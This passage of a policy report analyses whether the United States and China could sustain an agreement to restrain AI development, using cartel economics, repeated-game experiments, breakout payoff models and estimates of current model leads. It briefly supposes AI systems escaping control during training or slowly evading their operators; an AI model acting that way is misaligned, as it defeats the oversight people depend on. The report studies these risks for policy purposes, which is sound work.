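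Some evidence suggests that collusion is less common in more innovative industries. Smyth (2019), in *An Experiment on Innovation and Collusion*, examined 50 price conspiracies that the American authorities had prosecuted in manufacturing and found that 37 were in industries with below-average research spending. However, firms that collude may cut their research, so the pattern does not show whether low research spending leads to collusion or results from it.

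Smyth therefore also ran an experiment with 240 students, in groups of four, over 25 periods. In each period they could buy chances to develop a new product before setting prices. A successful innovator had a monopoly for that period, and the others competed to sell a standard product. When four sellers competed, the average price was between 8.62 and 8.72 experimental dollars if each attempt at innovation had a 5 percent chance of success, and between 8.36 and 8.63 if the chance was 15 or 25 percent. The competitive price was 8.25. The gap was weaker with three sellers and disappeared with two, the most relevant number for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Smyth attributes the gap to the extra practice that the low-innovation groups got in competing side by side. The experiment thus offers only indirect support for the argument that expected innovation devalues the future.

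### How likely must a breakout be to succeed?

A state considering a breakout has three outcomes to compare. Let *C* be the value of continued restraint, *W* the value of a breakout that succeeds, and *P* the value of racing after one that fails. Each figure covers the whole future, discounted to today, and *W* is greater than *C*, which is greater than *P*. Let *q* be the chance of success as the state judges it. A breakout is then worth *qW* + (1 − *q*)*P* on average, and restraint is at least as good when

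*q* ≤ (*C* − *P*) / (*W* − *P*).

The numbers below are illustrative.

| Continued restraint (*C*) | Racing after a failed breakout (*P*) | Winning (*W*) | Highest chance of success at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 500 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 60 | 200 | 28.6% |
| 80 | 60 | 500 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 500 | 20.0% |

If winning is worth five times as much as continued restraint, a state should break out even with a 10 percent chance of success. If winning is worth only twice as much, it should hold back unless its chance exceeds 28.6 percent. The decision therefore depends heavily on the size of *W*, which a shared risk of disaster would reduce.

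The condition can also be written as

*q*(*W* − *C*) ≤ (1 − *q*)(*C* − *P*).

The left side is the gain from winning multiplied by the chance of success, and the right side is the punishment multiplied by the chance of failure. With the values in the first row, a 5 percent chance of success gives an expected gain of 20 and an expected penalty of 38. At 15 percent, the gain rises to 60 and the penalty falls to 34. In Rotemberg and Saloner's boom, the gain rises but the penalty does not change.

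A cartel punishes every cheater it detects, but a state that attempts an AI breakout is punished only if it fails, so threatening a harsher punishment has a limited effect. In the last row, a state whose breakout fails loses everything it had under restraint, and the limit still rises only to 20 percent.

Since *q* is a judgement, it can be wrong. A government whose real chance is 3 percent, but whose advisers put it at 15 percent, will break out and probably fail, leaving both sides in a race that benefits neither. The agreement survives only if both governments avoid this mistake every year. Suppose each independently has a 10 percent chance per year of becoming overconfident enough to break out. The agreement then has an 81 percent chance of lasting one year and about a 35 percent chance of lasting five.

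The value of restraint is also a forecast. In the third row, the state expects the agreement to end soon, so *C* falls modestly, from 100 to 80. The limit, which is the chance of success that would justify breaking the agreement, falls by about half, from 9.1 to 4.5 percent.

### When both sides expect restraint to end

If both sides know when restraint will end, it may end sooner. Suppose both are sure that by year six the breakthrough will be so close that everyone will race. In theory, neither side then has a reason to hold back in year five, because the other will race in year six regardless. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, as it does in any agreement with a known last round, so the agreement fails immediately. The railroads' price cuts in January, before the price war they expected in the spring, may be an example.

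An uncertain end date undermines restraint less than a known one. Suppose restraint has a 20 percent chance of ending after any given year, so it lasts five years on average. Multiplying a discount factor of 0.8 by the 0.8 chance of continuing gives an effective discount factor of 0.64. That is still above the 0.5 needed in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the agreement can hold. Nobody knows the date of an AI breakthrough, which helps restraint. But if forecasts converge as the breakthrough approaches, the situation will become more like one with a known end date.

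*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2004) reports an experiment with 390 students in Los Angeles that compared games with a known end and games with an uncertain one. Some students played a prisoner's dilemma for exactly four rounds. Others had a three-in-four chance of another round after each one, which also gives four rounds on average. After some practice, 34.6 percent cooperated in the first round when they knew the end, compared with 46.2 percent when they did not. In the fourth round, 10.6 percent cooperated when they knew the end and 34.6 percent when they did not.

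A known end thus reduced cooperation from the start, but much less than perfectly rational play would have. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combined data from five earlier experiments with a new one to examine how cooperation unravels. With practice, most players settled on cooperating until a certain round, as long as their partner did, and defecting from then on. The best reply to someone who will defect in round five is to defect in round four, so the first defection gradually moves to earlier rounds.

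The process was slow. In the version of the new experiment most favourable to cooperation, students played up to 30 eight-round games with changing partners. Among pairs that got past the first round without a defection, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier about every ten games, while first-round cooperation rose to almost 90 percent. In the least favourable version, which had four rounds and a stronger temptation to defect, first-round cooperation soon fell to about 20 percent.

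Embrey and colleagues also found that longer games encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable. They compared an eight-round game with a strong temptation to defect and a four-round game with a weak one. They set the payoffs so that players in both games needed the same confidence in their partner for cooperation to be worthwhile. First-round cooperation was similar in both. If states behave the same way, a coming end date will do the most harm to an agreement that is worth little to them in the meantime.

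Cooperation need not unravel all the way back to the first round. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. For about a week, players defected earlier and earlier in the games, but then this shift stopped. Roughly 40 percent of the players kept cooperating until their partner defected, although this cost them money. David Kreps and colleagues had shown in 1982 that a purely selfish player may do best to cooperate until near the end if they believe enough others behave this way.

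But an agreement between two states requires both to keep cooperating. In the games Mao and colleagues observed, only 15 to 20 percent had no defections, about how often two such cooperators would meet by chance. States also won't have hundreds of low-stakes games to learn how the other side behaves.

Other experiments found that players cooperated no more when the end was uncertain. *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (Normann and Wallace, 2004) compared known, unknown and random endings and found no significant difference in cooperation. *Cooperation in indefinite games* (Smyth and Rodet, 2023) found the same for finite and indefinite games. *Indefinitely Repeated Contests* (Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth, 2018) also found this in games where players spend money to compete for a prize. Such games are closer to a technology race than the prisoner's dilemma is.

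*Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues) even found more cooperation in games with a known end than in games with a random one. Players could change their choices almost continuously, so a defector may have had little time to profit before the other side responded. If that is the explanation, fast detection could protect an AI agreement even when the parties can foresee its end. Overall, there is strong evidence that people defect just before a known end, but mixed evidence that a known end reduces cooperation much earlier.

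### Where the analogy fails

Cartels enrich their members at the expense of customers, so governments try to break them up. The US government, for example, has bought vaccines in a few large orders instead of many small ones. A firm that undercuts the others then gains more from each order, and its rivals have to wait longer for a chance to retaliate. A breakthrough would concentrate the stakes in the same way without anyone intending it. But restraint in AI is supposed to protect outsiders, although it would also delay any benefits they might get from the technology. Other governments would therefore have reason to help the two sides keep their agreement, for instance by reporting violations.

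Unlike a profit-maximising firm, a government also cares about security and prestige, and its leaders may leave office before a punishment takes effect. Rotemberg and Saloner conceded that endless punishment is less convincing when the members of an industry change over time, and the same is true when governments change. A new president may not feel bound by a predecessor's promises or threats. This could favour restraint if the new leader values agreements for their own sake, but it makes estimates of future losses much less reliable. A firm that loses a price war can also leave the market, while a state that loses a race may fear for its survival.

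Firms in a cartel respond to a boom that is already happening, but AI rivals would be responding to a forecast, and the breakthrough may never come. If an agreement survived a false alarm, the next one might be easier to withstand, since each side would have seen the other hold back under pressure. But a single alarm that both sides believed could end the agreement, leaving them racing for a capability that neither might ever reach.

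## Would an AI breakthrough bring an advantage worth breaking an agreement for?

A state would be most tempted to break an agreement if the breakthrough brought a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2014 as a level of technological and other advantages that would allow its holder "complete world domination". The advantage depends on what rivals have, so a technology that could have let a state conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today, according to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening destruction, since the dominant power must itself be safe from attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely.

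*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two advantages a state might gain from AI. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its opponents while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance too, and only this comes close to Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. But a government might still value subnuclear dominance more than continued restraint, so an agreement could fail even if AI can never bring world domination.

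### How AI might bring a decisive advantage

Leading laboratories are usually only months apart, so many accounts of a decisive advantage begin with automated AI research. If each model speeds up work on the next, whoever automates first may widen their lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that a lead of "mere months" could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. If AI progress became ten times faster, a rival six months behind would be missing what used to be five years of progress. Such a gap would open only if better AI sped up research faster than the remaining problems got harder, and if the rival could not steal or copy the results in the meantime.

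Cyber operations are the quickest way to use a lead, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can already find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. A cyberattack would be decisive only if the attacker could reach the target's most important systems, the flaws in those systems had not been fixed, and the damage lasted long enough for the attacker to exploit it.

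AI could also speed up the invention of weapons. Trying ten thousand solutions to a hard scientific problem has almost always cost too much, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that cheap AI agents may make it worthwhile even if each attempt will probably fail. If each independent attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, 5,000 attempts have a better than 99 percent chance of producing at least one success. The advantage then depends on having enough computing power and energy to make the attempts, a quick way to tell which designs work, and factories that can build the weapon before the rival catches up.

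The largest advantage would be the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might find hidden submarines, track mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops any retaliation. The attacker would have to destroy or intercept almost every weapon, since a handful that got through could destroy its cities.

Faster economic growth would bring an advantage more slowly. AI agents that can do skilled work in effect turn chips into workers, so a country with more chips could outgrow its rivals. Its advantage becomes decisive only if it keeps growing faster for years and can use its wealth to control them.

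### Why the advantage might be smaller

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single advance would be decisive. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking.) AI may improve in many small steps, none large enough to let the leader dominate a rival one step behind. A system at level 30 might defeat a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then need a large lead, and its rival has several ways to keep that lead small.

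Theft is the most direct way for a rival to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level five means protection against the most determined state hackers. A rival can also use distillation, training its own model on the answers of a better one. If each further advance costs more than the last, catching up is cheaper than moving ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, which helps followers too. A desperate rival might also sabotage the leader's data centres.

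These obstacles could weaken, because AI might help companies secure their models, and rapid automated research could advance faster than thieves can steal the results. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice between restraint and racing with a payoff table like the prisoner's dilemma. At first, a state gets 3 if both sides hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the payoff for joint racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because of doubts about a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

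That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a cautious state would still race. With these payoffs, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back, so racing is better if it has any doubt about its rival. The smaller prize removes only the temptation to exploit a trusted rival. Holding back becomes the better reply to a trusted rival only if the payoff for racing alone falls below 3, as in the assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as a ranking, and they also argue that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

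The most detailed case against a strategic monopoly comes from the political scientist James Fearon. His essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by Perry World House and RAND, argues that AGI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would work only if thousands of uncertain steps all went right, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect their controls from outside networks. A cyberattack on the command system would probably disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow with a physical attack before the defender recovered.

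Missile defence has a similar weakness. Even if AI made it perfect, a state could deliver nuclear weapons by underwater drone or smuggle them into the other country in advance. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could find every smuggled bomb or control the minds of enemy generals. But he thinks anyone who assumes such powers can no longer have a useful discussion about policy.

Nuclear weapons also limit the military advantage a country can gain from economic growth. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, the United States still could not safely conquer China even if AI made the American economy several times larger. Fearon's argument does allow for smaller gains, however. Better targeting and cyberattacks could decide a fight over territory that neither side would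 start a nuclear war for, and he mentions a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Leaders who care a great deal about Taiwan might find that reason enough to break an agreement.

Weapons also take time to build. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, expects that major economies and militaries would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a government to field a new capability in "weeks, not years", and its examples include finding software flaws and coordinating drones. Both could be right, because new software can improve an army's existing drones much faster than a factory can produce a new kind. The value of a lead then depends on whether it lasts long enough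 to be used.

### How long are the leads now?

In 2026 tests, China's best publicly released models were less than a year behind America's. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the lag looked more like two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included some that are not public, so its estimate is more reliable.

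Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks a related gap, between open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, and closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is a rough guide to the national one. It is becoming less reliable because some Chinese laboratories now keep their best models closed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a leading Chinese open-weight model with earlier American models. The lags for GLM-5.2 below run from the release of the American model it matched.

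| Model or group that is behind | Ability tested | Date of result | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Overall | October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | May 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight models | Overall | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | July 2026 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | July 2026 | about 4 months | CAISI |
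| Open-weight models | Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

A model only a few months behind can be much less capable. In CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, the odds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would solve a given task were more than ten times those for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The difference also varies by subject. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both scored about 99 percent on a set of advanced school mathematics problems. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Mythos Preview scored 57. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, also performed far below the newest American models.

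Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the April 2026 advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Yet in its tests, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months, compared with six to ten months previously, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI regards the lag as "preparation time", during which defenders can use the better models to repair their systems. The makers of Firefox used Mythos Preview this way and fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

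A lead in cyber capabilities therefore loses value as defenders fix vulnerabilities. When defenders are slow, even a follower can do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a later Chinese open-weight model, used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to create working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Computing power could make future leads longer. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, cited estimates that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, and that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total computing power. Anthropic believes that America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping smuggling and distillation. The company has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors,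 but its view fits the evidence. China produces far fewer chips, yet its models are only months behind, which suggests that copying and foreign hardware have helped it keep up.

A lead of four to eight months is long enough to use a new hacking technique but probably too short to build a new class of weapon in large numbers. On present evidence, a breakthrough would most likely bring a temporary advantage, strongest in cyber operations. That could change if automated research made each month of lead worth far more, or if a laboratory that kept its best model secret were further ahead than these tests can show. A breakout from the agreement would probably involve both automated research and a secret model.

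### The prize that governments believe in

A state decides whether to break an agreement based on its own estimate of the advantage it would gain, which may be wrong. Suppose a decisive advantage is worth 500 and a temporary lead 150, compared with 100 for continued restraint and 60 for racing after a failed breakout. Under the breakout condition, a government that is sure the lead would be temporary should hold back unless its chance of success is above 44 percent. That threshold falls to 32 percent if the government sees a 10 percent chance that the breakthrough would be decisive, and to 15 percent if it sees a 50 percent chance. An agreement could therefore break down even if Fearon's argument is correct, if enough officials doubted it.

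American leaders often describe AI as a contest with one winner. Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes him but objects that the winner might not be the United States. Feith, a former National Security Council official, told senators in June 2026 that "America must win the AI race with China". In his written testimony, he cited Vladimir Putin's 2017 prediction that the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Officials also expect powerful AI soon. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that in April the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four English-speaking allies, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months rather than years away.

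Company leaders have encouraged this view. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has called for measures that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Anthropic itself warns that AI could alter the balance of power, but it rejects the word "race" because there may be no finish line after which one side has won for good. On that view, a state that falls behind could still recover and retaliate.

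Chinese beliefs are harder to establish, and much of the evidence comes from Western observers. Anthropic reports that Chinese military strategists see AI as the way to catch up with and eventually surpass the US military. It also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared Mythos Preview to a "fully automatic Gatling gun" facing people who were still sharpening their swords. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), who found no sign of a race to AGI in China's public rhetoric or known investments. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let America reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. China's official AI+ programme, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, fits that strategy.

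If Beijing cares more about using AI than about inventing it first, Washington may be more tempted to break an agreement, since it is ahead and more confident of winning. But China's leaders could quickly change their view if they saw the United States preparing for a decisive breakthrough.

### Is the period before AGI the most dangerous?

Two contributors to the Perry World House and RAND collection disagree about whether reaching AGI quickly would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while states are unsure what their rivals can do or intend. She expects this period to last 15 to 30 years and would shorten it by developing AGI faster. Her proposal assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. Once AGI exists, she thinks, it could help leaders predict how an opponent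 would interpret their actions, and so avoid wars caused by misreadings.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, sees the speed of AI development as the danger. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. Outside testers often get only days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He also fears that a state might attack first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

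That attack would happen in the uncertain period that worries Kreps, so the two agree on more than their conclusions suggest. They disagree over whether hurrying would reduce the uncertainty. Kreps admits that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it, which is another prisoner's dilemma. A race would strengthen the incentive to hide, and without openness her faster route would bring more powerful systems without making it clearer who has them. Her argument does identify a drawback of mutual restraint, since pacing would prolong the period in which each side has to guess how close the other is. An agreement would have to make up for this by giving each side a better view of the other's work.

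## Can shared danger keep rivals from racing?

This report has so far assumed that a state whose breakout fails loses only the benefits of mutual restraint. But the AI it builds might also escape its control and ruin both sides, which makes a breakout less attractive. Whether this danger keeps rivals from racing depends on whether holding back makes a disaster less likely or only leaves the rival to cause it.

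In the earlier example, continued restraint was worth *C* = 100, racing after a failed breakout *P* = 60 and winning *W* = 500. Suppose that any breakout, successful or not, has a chance *h* of ruining both sides, and count ruin as zero. The danger multiplies the value of a breakout by 1 − *h*, so restraint is at least as good when

*q* ≤ [*C* / (1 − *h*) − *P*] / (*W* − *P*).

| Chance that a breakout ruins both sides (*h*) | Highest chance of success at which restraint holds |
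|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% |
| 5% | 10.3% |
| 10% | 11.6% |
| 20% | 14.8% |
| 50% | 31.8% |
| 80% | 100% |

A 20 percent chance of ruining both countries raises the limit by less than six percentage points, because the prize is so large. The increase also depends on how bad ruin is. If ruin counts as −500, as bad as winning is good, the same chance raises the limit to 43 percent.

The table assumes that restraint is safe. If both sides faced the same 20 percent danger even if they held back, say because someone else was about to build the system, it would reduce the value of restraint and of a breakout in the same proportion. The limit would fall back to 9.1 percent. Formal models of the AI race reach opposite conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about whether restraint is safe.

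### Danger as the breakthrough approaches

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon 2025), models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss when AGI arrives. Suppose the first country to reach AGI gets 100 and the other gets 20, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. Accelerating alone then raises its expected payoff by 0.2 × 80 = 16, before subtracting the shared loss. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is below 16 and in an assurance game if it is above 16.

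In a second version, AGI arrives in each round with probability *m*, and each country sticks to one speed until it does. Write *G* for the expected gain from accelerating alone, *L* for the shared loss, and *b* for what a country gains per round before AGI by holding back alongside its rival. Restraint is stable when

[*m* / (1 − *m*)] × (*G* − *L*) < *b*.

The next table gives the left side of this condition for *G* = 16.

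| Chance that AGI arrives this round | Shared loss of 10 | Shared loss of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | −1 |
| 25% | 2 | −3 |
| 50% | 6 | −9 |

With a shared loss of 10 and *b* = 3, restraint holds when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and fails when the chance reaches 50 percent. With a shared loss of 25, the effect reverses, and restraint becomes stable once the chance reaches 50 percent, even if holding back costs a country 5 per round in lost business (*b* = −5). An approaching breakthrough therefore undermines restraint only if the gain from racing alone exceeds the shared loss.

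Abraham and colleagues also analyse a grim trigger. If AGI is certain to arrive in the current round, their condition for cooperation reduces to *L* > *G*. The threat of later racing no longer deters anyone, but the shared danger still does, whereas a cartel in a boom has only the threat of later punishment to deter cheating.

The result generously assumes that the two countries agree about the size of the danger and that acceleration by either one is enough to cause the full loss. Under the second assumption, a country that starts a race creates the whole danger, and its rival can't reduce that danger by staying out.

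*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a more hostile game, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Decisive new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first each make the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

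### Racing and pacing around a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model danger as a gap between what AI can do and what safety work can handle. Two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

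Neither firm faces any risk of disaster while both stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs if none has occurred yet. The hazard may grow as the leader moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*), where α > β > 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that gains one unit of capability while its rival gains none earns about 7.4 times as much as before. If both gain a unit, each earns about 2.7 times as much.

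Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways to behave. Under racing, both firms always develop at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level at the threshold advance with it at speed *g*, and a leader that is not too far ahead of safety waits for its rival to catch up. To sum up the danger of a race that starts at the threshold, they use the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make the race worth the same to the firms. Their main theorem, for strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety, has two cutoffs:

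| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; no permanent pacing from the threshold |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing; racing by both in every situation is not stable |

The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is how much faster each firm's profit grows when both race at speed 1 than when both hold back at speed *g*. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms do better by racing, even after allowing for disaster. Neither firm wants restraint in this case, so trust and monitoring could not produce it.

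Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but a firm that slows down alone achieves little. Its racing rival catches up and then crosses the threshold by itself, so the firm has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races at once. Two level firms that paced together would get 0.4 each.

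The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival keeps racing. By slowing from 1 to *g*, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α, but until the rival catches up, the leader alone decides whether anyone passes the threshold. If the hazard exceeds the lost profit growth, the leader gains by slowing for a while, whatever the rival does.

These cutoffs are high. If racing together would make profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster than pacing, pacing could last only if the hazard were at least about 0.2 a year, which means an 18 percent chance of disaster in the first year. But these firms care only about their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to society. They think the results might extend to the United States and China. A government that values its citizens' lives should be willing to pace at a lower hazard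 than these firms would.

Faster safety research also helps. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because firms give up less when they keep pace with safety. Faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, and so more tempting, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the first.

They also allow firms to use a grim trigger, a threat to race permanently if a rival stops pacing. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing together. Firms aren't tempted to defect for a short-term gain, as cartel members are, because each sees its rival's speed at once and can respond before a defector has gained anything. If firms can hide their development, that temptation returns.

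The model has no decisive breakthrough, since profits rise smoothly and no lead is final, but its formulas give some idea of how a larger prize would affect restraint. If a firm's own progress becomes more valuable, so that α = 4 while β stays at 1, the cutoffs rise from 0.5 and 1 to 1.5 and 2. Pacing then becomes possible only at three times the previous hazard. If the larger prize comes at the rival's expense, with α = 4 and β = 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 2. Pacing is possible at the same hazard as before, but racing stays stable up to twice the old level. A breakthrough that mainly decides which firm dominates would therefore leave restraint possible but dependent on the firms' confidence in each other.

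### When restraint starts too late

Two firms already far beyond the threshold may not pause even when the hazard is high. While they wait for safety research, their existing systems remain dangerous and they lose growth. If the wait is long enough, they prefer to keep racing.

The tolerable wait can be short. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, a discount rate of 3, and the other values as before, two level firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, during which racing would have raised their profits by about 13 percent. The same firms would have paced indefinitely had they started at the threshold. This is a problem for agreements like Wagman's, whose limits first apply when warning signs appear, because safety may by then be too far behind for the rivals to pause.

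*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model, assumes that danger comes only from developing AI further and that stopping is permanent. A firm that stops keeps its current technology without adding to the risk, so it is never too late to stop. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race never goes past the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm left racing alone at that point would stop too, so either firm can stop first, knowing the other will follow.

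The assumption that fits AI depends on the kind of accident. An AI escaping during training is a danger of development, so a pause prevents it. An existing model that criminals misuse, or that slowly evades its operators, stays dangerous during a pause. A real agreement would face both kinds of danger, and would probably have to restrict using existing systems as well as building new ones.

### Why danger may fail to deter

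Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger will not stop the race. Two states can each deploy AGI. Suppose the deployed AI is safe with probability *s*, in which case the state that deployed it gets a prize *V* and the other gets nothing. Otherwise both lose *D*. Deploying costs *I*. The two payoffs are

leader: *sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*

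follower: −(1 − *s*)*D*.

The expected loss from ruin appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I* / *s*, however large *D* is.

When *s* is 0.5, *I* is 10 and *D* is 200, a state prefers leading to following if the prize exceeds 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 220. With a prize of 100, the leader expects a payoff of −60 and the follower −100, so each state hurries to deploy first even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range between 20 and 220 the "suicide region". Doubling *D* to 400 raises the upper end of the range to 420 and leaves the lower end at 20.

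Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that holds back can expect to survive. With the same numbers, it would take a prize of 220 to make a nuclear first strike worthwhile, and a more destructive war would raise that figure.

Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. If that outcome is worth zero, it is better than both −60 and −100. Deploying first has an expected loss everywhere in the suicide region, so a state that is sure its rival will wait should wait too, which makes this an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

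Tan acknowledges the difference in assumptions. Abraham and colleagues study states that can still choose whether a race begins, whereas Tan studies a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration as given. Both situations could arise under the same agreement, and shared danger is better at preserving an agreement than at reviving one that has broken down. While both sides comply, the danger gives each a reason to continue. Once one side believes the other has started a breakout, its own restraint no longer prevents the disaster, and Tan's reasoning applies.

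### How bad must a disaster be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) estimates how bad losing control must be before a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, serves a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing to make their work as safe as possible. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A pausing state is slower, but it can still win, and does so safely. If the states are equally capable and one pauses, the other raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent by racing.

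Their formulas give two thresholds for equally matched states. Both express the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

| Assumptions | Cost at which a state pauses if its rival does | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage reduced to 70 percent | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

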